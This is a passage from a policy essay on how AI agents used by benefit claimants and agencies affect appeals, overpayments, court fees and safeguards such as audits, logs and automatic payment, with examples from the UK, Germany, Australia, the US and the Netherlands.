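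An agent also needs authority to act. The DWP can appoint someone to manage the claim of a person who can't do so herself, and it will talk to a representative if the claimant consents. Both arrangements are designed for a human or an organisation. A claimant can bypass them by giving software her password, but she then has little proof of what she allowed it to do. The risk is much greater if the software can accept a settlement than if it can only read letters. If it accepted a low offer that she had told it to refuse, the agency could argue that it had no way of knowing about her instruction.

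She might then turn to the agent's supplier. British consumer law requires companies to provide paid services with reasonable care and skill, and limits how far their terms can exclude this duty. A person using a free chatbot has a much weaker claim. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate injury, damaged property and lost data, not a lost benefit. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

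### An overpayment caused by both agents

Suppose a woman who receives £114.60 a week for daily living under PIP spends ten weeks in hospital. The payments should stop after 28 days, so the DWP should not pay her for the last six weeks.

Her agent correctly reports that she has gone into hospital. In week three, it misreads a message about a move to another ward and tells the DWP that she has gone home. At the end of week seven, the DWP's agent receives hospital records showing that she is still in hospital. It files them without stopping the payments. This is an invented example that uses real legal rules.

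| Weeks | Overpaid | Cause | Must she repay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | £343.80 | Her agent's false report | Probably |
| 8 to 10 | £343.80 | The false report and the DWP's failure to act on the hospital's records | Open to dispute |

The DWP can recover PIP that it paid because of a false statement or a failure to report something, even an innocent one. This rule covers the first three weeks. For the last three, she can argue that the DWP knew the truth and paid by its own mistake. The DWP can reply that her false report was still one of the causes, an argument that has succeeded in older cases without AI. If her agent had reported everything correctly, she would owe nothing. But under Universal Credit, the main British payment for people on low incomes, the DWP could reclaim all £687.60 even if the mistake were entirely its own.

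To make her argument, she has to prove when the hospital's records arrived. Only the DWP's system shows this, so her case depends on the right to see the file. She also needs her own agent's record of what it sent and why.

Suing her agent's supplier would achieve little, because she was never entitled to the £687.60. Having to repay it is not much of a loss in legal terms, however hard it is to find the money. The DWP's supplier is also unlikely to pay if the DWP gets its money back from her. But if the agent's mistake made her miss an appeal and lose a valid award at this rate, she would be almost £6,000 a year worse off, which might be worth suing over.

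### Is existing law enough?

Existing law has already worked against several bad systems, which is the best argument for relying on it. Idaho's claimants won with a test from 1976, and the orders that ended Robodebt's averaging rested on the ordinary rule that a decision needs evidence. Verboeket and van den Brink describe the general principles of Dutch administrative law as a safety net where specific rules are missing. Pasquale thinks British and Australian courts could use existing doctrines to require that a person really consider each case, although he accepts that the United States may need new legislation.

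These victories came slowly and required lawyers. The Idaho lawsuit had run for more than four years by the 2016 ruling, in which the judge awarded the plaintiffs over $400,000 in legal fees. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that individuals shouldn't be responsible for discovering and challenging unlawful systems. He wants the UK to assess systems before agencies use them, make approvals for risky ones expire, and create an independent regulator.

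Gaikwad and colleagues identify a related weakness in some rules, which place a duty on an agency but give the people affected no way to enforce it. They found that North Carolina's framework tells agencies to notify people affected by AI but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency never sends the notice, a claimant can't rely on the framework to complain, and she may not know there is anything to complain about.

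Others think the old rights are a poor fit for automated decisions. Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* predicts that once software is clearly better than officials, the ban on surrendering discretion will make services worse. Human judgment risks treating similar people differently, and the article would accept a little more of the opposite risk, that software treats different people alike. It would also have courts ask whether the agency bought, tested and documented the system properly.

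*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* also proposes that courts examine the system, but it builds on existing duties. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it uses, recording its purpose, tests and versions. The agency would also have to follow a new public procedure whenever an update in effect changes the rule the system applies. If an update raised refusals for late forms from 30% to 50%, for example, the agency might have to consult the public first. The Arkansas court had already stopped a new way of allocating care because the state hadn't adopted it properly. The proposal would extend that protection to changes that nobody at the agency wrote down, or perhaps even noticed.

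Its third idea, that courts should defer more to agencies that have audited their AI to a set standard, is riskier for claimants. Idaho estimated that its tool set an adequate budget for at least 85% of people, so the tool might have passed an audit that measured only averages. The judge rejected the state's use of averages because hundreds of people still had less than they needed. Deference would be safer if audits had to report errors separately for groups such as people with unusual diagnoses, and if claimants could always show that the system had got their own case wrong, even if it had passed its audit.

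## How can agencies keep appeals open and errors correctable?

An agency that suddenly gets twice as many appeals can discourage people from filing them, or it can find ways to handle more. Schmitz and colleagues sort governments' responses to surges this way. In 56% of their 84 cases, the government had responded explicitly, usually with a small measure such as guidance on using AI.

| Response | Share of the 84 cases | How soon it can help | Main drawback |
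|---|---|---|---|
| Adding friction, such as fees, caps or in-person appointments | 17% | Often during the surge itself | Deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most |
| Using AI to process requests | 25% | After some preparation | Legal limits and dependence on suppliers |
| Redesigning the service | 15%, all small changes | Years, for a major reform | High initial cost, and often a new law |

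Agencies can make it harder to file submissions in crude or precise ways. Japanese authorities took a crude approach when they blocked submissions to a public consultation by IP address. A Dutch reform was more precise. It stopped firms that help people object to property valuations from collecting fees on certain types of request, but residents could still object themselves.

Schmitz and colleagues expect friction, such as fees or caps on requests, to keep most services running, and fear that governments will choose it because nothing else works fast enough. But fees and caps do little about long requests, and charging for each letter gives people a good reason to put everything into one.

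Faster processing has limits too, because it doesn't reduce the benefits owed when more people claim. The DWP bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. Suppose a million people qualify for a benefit worth £4,000 a year, and 70% claim it. If AI agents raise that to 85%, the benefit costs another £600 million a year. A government that won't pay this may cut the amount or narrow the eligibility rules.

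### Germany's proposed fee for urgent applications

In November 2026, Saxony's justice minister, Constanze Geiert, was considering a fee for lawsuits in the social courts (Die Sachsen News, *Bericht*, 2026). She said the courts were overloaded and receiving submissions of up to 300 pages. Three days later, taz reported that the justice ministers of the German states wanted measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". Their conference is examining a contribution from applicants (Schebitz, *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, 2026). Its decisions are not binding, but the federal justice ministry often follows them.

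The ministers took a different view in 2023 and supported keeping the social courts free of charge because of the constitution's commitment to a welfare state and to effective legal protection. In January 2026 the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the states in federal lawmaking, still wanted to keep access free while dealing with people who repeatedly file hopeless cases.

Judges have good reasons to want action on AI-written cases. Richterbund Hessen's *Justiz im Wandel* (2026), a magazine of the state's judges' association, reports that people almost always file these cases as urgent applications, at least in part. Courts handle these before older lawsuits, including some about people's basic needs. Most of the AI-written cases are currently unfounded, but judges can't dispose of them quickly because they first have to work out what the claimant wants from a jumble of requests,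 some of which contradict each other or don't exist in procedural law.

A fee that deters only these cases is hard to design. Many urgent applications concern basic income support, and the applicants typically say they can't pay for rent or food. Some of them couldn't afford a fee, but if they are exempt, the fee won't apply to many of the people behind the surge. Charging only for AI-written applications would require the courts to recognise AI writing reliably.

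Suppose 1,000 people apply for an urgent order and 200 of them have a good case. A fee deters half of those with a weak case and 30% of those with a good one. The court then gets 540 applications, 46% fewer than before, and the share of good cases rises from 20% to 26%. The fee looks like a success in the court's statistics because they omit the 60 people who needed an order but didn't apply. These numbers are invented, but the same omission could hide the harm done by any fee.

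Courts can already charge people who culpably delay a case or abusively pursue a hopeless one. This is fairer, but the judge has to read the file first, and a claimant who honestly believed a chatbot isn't acting abusively. *Den Rechtsstaat nicht nur KI-fähig, sondern auch KI-fest machen!* (Reeßing, 2026), a statement from the Neue Richter\*innenvereinigung, proposes advance payments in family courts to deter abuse, particularly applications that merely repeat earlier ones. In June, the association suggested a gentler approach for the social courts, with easy online access and help for people who file.

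The social courts have coped with more cases before. New cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), a large welfare association. But the courts were already slow before the surge. At the end of 2024, they had 325,206 lawsuits pending, and the average lawsuit took 17 months.

Others want to add capacity. The judges' association in Saxony-Anhalt wants professional AI tools so that its members can keep up with AI-generated filings from citizens, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* (2026). Lawyers in Bavaria's governing party, the CSU, want AI assistance for courts and agencies as well as limits on abusive submissions, Bayerische Staatszeitung reports.

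Expanding capacity could also include more human advice. Sell reports that Harald Thomé of the welfare group Tacheles wants the state to at least double what it pays lawyers for helping poor clients out of court, and to let qualified advice centres represent people in court. If state-funded lawyers had handled all of the half a million objections to jobcentres in 2025 at twice the current rate of €102 per case, the state would have paid about €102 million before tax and expenses. That is an upper limit, since many people wouldn't use a lawyer. Higher pay would take time to reverse the shortage of specialists, but lawyers can advise clients against filing hopeless cases, which is a more precise way to discourage them than a filing fee.

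### Australia's proposed fee for information requests

In 2025 the Australian government proposed bringing back application fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. The concern has some basis, since Schmitz and colleagues found organised campaigns that submitted such requests in bulk. They list reintroducing the fees among the responses that appear effective, but their study is not evidence that the fees would work, because elsewhere it says only that Australia had considered them.

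Under the government's bill, people asking for their own personal information would not pay a fee. A Robodebt recipient could have requested her own file for free, but a charity asking how often the department had lost at the tribunal would have had to pay. The fee would apply to the requests most likely to reveal an error that affects many people.

A fee that started with a person's fifth request in a year, for example, would spare most people and charge those who file in bulk. But the agency would have to know who was asking, which would be a problem for whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

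### Do hurdles keep out the right people?

The economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that making benefits tiresome to claim can direct them to the people who need them most. Suppose everyone would pay €50 to avoid filling in a long form. A family short of food values the benefit at €200 and applies, while a comfortable family values it at €30 and doesn't. If an AI agent fills in the form, both families apply, and the agency loses an inexpensive way to tell them apart.

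The argument works only if the hurdle is about equally hard for everyone. Deshpande and Li (2019) studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, so the closures disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified. The effect was especially large for those with little education and low earnings.

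Other evidence partly supports Nichols and Zeckhauser. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) told older people in Pennsylvania that they probably qualified for food assistance, and helped some of them apply. Enrolment rose, but the people who responded were on average healthier and had higher incomes than those who enrolled without prompting. They still qualified, though, so this counts against making applications easier only if the programme is meant for the worst off rather than for everyone who is eligible.

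If some people have AI agents, a long form takes them a few minutes and everyone else an afternoon. The form then mainly keeps out people without a good agent, whatever their needs. The argument for screening people with long forms is even weaker for appeals, because a tribunal is looking for wrong decisions, and willingness to do paperwork is a poor guide to whether the agency made a mistake.

### Who gets a good agent?

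In *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Jordan and Peixoto warn that the rich will have agents to deal with taxes, permits and medical appointments while everybody else keeps queuing. People with money already pay to avoid bureaucracy, as middle-class Brazilians do when they hire intermediaries called *despachantes*. Jordan and Peixoto argue that if governments ban or ignore agents, companies will operate in a legal grey area and charge high prices to cover the risk.

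Free chatbots already write objections for people who could not afford a lawyer, as German courts have noticed. But the most capable agents cost money, and bargaining experiments suggest that people with a weak agent may not realise that it is weak.

Jordan and Peixoto want governments to approve a list of agents and create an "agent power of attorney" that would let a person authorise a listed agent to sign for them in specified services. The power of attorney would also give claimants proof of authority, which they lack when they just hand over a password. The state would pay companies a fixed fee for each application their agents completed successfully, and would offer a public agent from the start. The proposal is modelled on open banking, in which authorised companies can manage people's accounts with their permission.

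They acknowledge that slow approval could leave the list full of poor tools and lead the rich to buy better ones elsewhere, while lax approval could let in fraudsters. If the state pays a fixed fee of £20 per application, a company makes money on a change of address that costs it £1 and loses money on a disability claim that costs it £40. Appeals would need a separate payment, and a company that depends on the government for its place on the list may hesitate to help thousands of people challenge the government's decisions.

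A public agent would not automatically be safe either. Jordan and Peixoto give the example of Direct File, a free US tax filing service that launched in 2024 after years of opposition from tax preparation firms. The US government has since ended it.

### No recovery before review

A rule against collecting disputed debts, like the one the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended, would have protected Grant Bauserman's tax refund in Michigan. It would have helped Deanna Amato in Australia only if the department had also been required to make sure she knew about the debt.

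Germany already has such a rule for many benefit debts, since an objection or lawsuit normally suspends the order to repay. The drawback, according to the Bundesrat, is that some people file a lawsuit and then do nothing, because the agency can't collect in the meantime. It adds that when the court tells them to pursue the case or lose it, specialist lawyers often use the full three months allowed for a reply, and it suggests shortening this to two months.

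AI agents would make this tactic easier to use. Still, an agency can usually collect a debt a year later, whereas a family that loses its rent money may be evicted before anyone reviews the debt.

The German rule generally doesn't stop a jobcentre from cutting or ending basic income support, so people who need the money have to ask a court for an urgent order. Dutch parents would have needed a rule that also covered ongoing payments, because the tax office stopped paying them before it investigated. Such a rule is more expensive, since the agency may never recover what it pays while an objection is pending. But if payments continued until someone had reviewed the objection, fewer people would need an urgent order.

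### Reopening every similar case

In Robodebt, the department neither appealed against the tribunal's rulings nor applied them to other people's debts. A law could require an agency that loses a case to act within 60 days, either by appealing or by stopping its use of the method and finding everyone affected. The deadline after Terry Carney's tribunal decision of 8 March 2017 would then have fallen in early May, two and a half years before the government stopped using income averaging.

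The main burden is recalculating old cases. Michigan's review of its fraud findings showed that an agency can do this on a large scale, at least under outside pressure. The rule would not have helped Dutch parents while the highest court still sided with the tax office.

Agencies could also pause similar objections while a few test cases go to the highest court. Richterbund Hessen and its allies want this in a dispute over judges' and civil servants' pay, to avoid thousands of near-identical lawsuits. They also promise a template for the objections. Benefit claimants who use AI to send thousands of similar objections could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

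In Germany, claimants can ask an agency to re-examine a decision even after the appeal deadline has passed. In November 2025 the conference of German justice ministers (Justizministerkonferenz, 2025) asked the federal government to examine restrictions on these requests, such as a time limit or a ban for people who have already had a court ruling. In the Dutch affair, such a ban would have excluded parents who had appealed and lost, but not those who had never gone to court.

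### Random audits of decisions nobody appealed

Nobody had appealed any of the roughly 44,000 wrong fraud findings that Michigan's review uncovered. An audit could have found the problem quickly. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 20% are wrong. A random sample of 400 would usually give an estimated error rate between 16% and 24%. Reviewing the sample at two hours per decision would take 800 hours, or about half a year for one official.

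A sample of 400 decisions can easily miss rare mistakes. If a coding error affects one decision in 1,000, there is a 67% chance that the sample won't include it. To catch an error like Arkansas's with cerebral palsy, auditors would also have to take separate samples of people with less common conditions. They must also be free to question the rule itself, because auditors who had only checked whether staff followed Robodebt's procedure could have found very few mistakes.

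Under a federal programme, US states already audit random samples of the unemployment claims they pay and refuse. Michigan took part while MiDAS was producing false fraud accusations, so an audit programme doesn't guarantee that agencies catch every kind of error. In the Netherlands, the random check of the tax office's accusations of malice or gross negligence came only in 2020, about eight years after the start of the period it covered.

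### Published reversal rates and waiting times

Agencies can publish how often reviewers and judges overturn their decisions with little extra work, because agencies and courts already hold most of the data. In Michigan, publishing these rates would have given legislators a reason to ask why judges upheld so few fraud findings, and claimants a reason to appeal.

The figures should include cases in which the agency gives in before a hearing. They should also include the reason for each reversal, since a reversal is less worrying when the claimant found a missing payslip than when the agency misread the law. The German welfare groups' figures on successful objections show that this is possible.

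Britain has published figures on benefit appeals for years, but the Department for Work and Pensions still phoned claimants with low offers. Publishing figures helps mainly if someone has to respond to them, for example if a reversal rate above 30% automatically triggers an audit. Published waiting times should also include unfinished cases, so that a growing queue shows up early.

### Structured forms and verified identity

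A social court could replace the 300-page submission with a form where people state which payment they need, by when, and whether they have already applied to the jobcentre. The last answer would help the court spot people who have come to it before applying, a mistake that chatbots often encourage. In Justizministerkonferenz's *Experimentierklauseln in den Prozessordnungen der Fachgerichtsbarkeiten* (2026), German justice ministers supported giving specialised courts, including the social courts, room to experiment, as the civil courts already do with online procedures.

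Forms can also create errors, as happened in Brazil with a question about whether a mother had left work. An agency should test each question on real claimants before using it, and leave space for facts the questions don't cover, such as that a claimant keeps leaving the gas on.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend verified digital identity for the services most exposed to surges. With it, an agency can limit how many requests each person makes, hinder bulk submissions under false names, and fill in information it already has. More than 100 jurisdictions have some of the infrastructure, though its quality varies widely. But the researchers also list identity checks among the ways governments have deterred people in the past. A check that takes seconds on a new phone may exclude people who don't have one, so the agency would have to keep offices where people can prove their identity in person.

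Verifying identity would not have prevented or corrected the main errors in Robodebt, Arkansas or the Dutch affair, where the agencies already knew whose money they were taking. A strict limit on appeals could make such errors worse, since a person who gets a wrong decision every month needs to appeal each one.

### Logs of what each agent did

If Michigan's software had logged which documents it opened, Nathan Gazza's missing fax would have been easy to spot. A useful log would also record the model's version, its instructions, its recommendation, and anything the official changed. If an update made the model stricter, auditors could then find the cases the update affected.

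The claimant's agent should keep a record of what it sent and what the claimant approved. This raises a privacy problem, because people may tell their agent things about their health or family that they would never tell an agency. The agency could issue a dated receipt for everything it receives, and the claimant could keep the rest of the record private unless she needed it for an appeal.

Storing logs takes less work than reading them, although AI can help with the reading. No benefits system appears to log both citizens' and agencies' agents yet. Logs would also help less when the rule itself is the problem. A perfect log of Robodebt would have shown the system dividing yearly incomes by 26, which officials already knew.

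### A named official

Robodebt's legal problem passed between two departments, and many of the people involved could believe that someone else was dealing with it. If one senior official had been required to certify every year that the system was lawful, and had the power to switch it off, it would have been harder to leave legal advice in draft or a tribunal ruling unread.

A signature is not enough, however. The head of the social services department signed a letter telling the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful, but had not checked whether it was. The official who signs should therefore have to attach the final legal advice, the latest audit and a list of the appeals the agency has lost.

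This safeguard costs little, but it could easily produce a scapegoat if the agency gives the job to a junior manager who can't stop the system. The official should also still have to answer questions after leaving.

### Payment without an application

The state can sometimes pay benefits without waiting for a claim. Austria has paid family allowance this way after most births since 2015, because the authorities already know about the birth and who the parents are. These parents don't have to discover the benefit or fill in a form, so having a good agent matters much less.

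Paying benefits automatically, without a claim, works best when eligibility depends on facts that the state already records. It is harder for a disability benefit such as the UK's Personal Independence Payment, because no register shows whether a person can cook "safely". Even for simple benefits, several agencies may have to connect their records, which can take years and often needs new legislation. The government also has to pay people who would never have claimed.

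The biggest risk is bad data, such as the faulty entries in Brazil's register of jobs and contributions. If a register wrongly lists someone as eligible, she may later have to repay money she never asked for. If it leaves her out, she gets neither a payment nor a refusal she could appeal, so the agency still has to accept ordinary applications.
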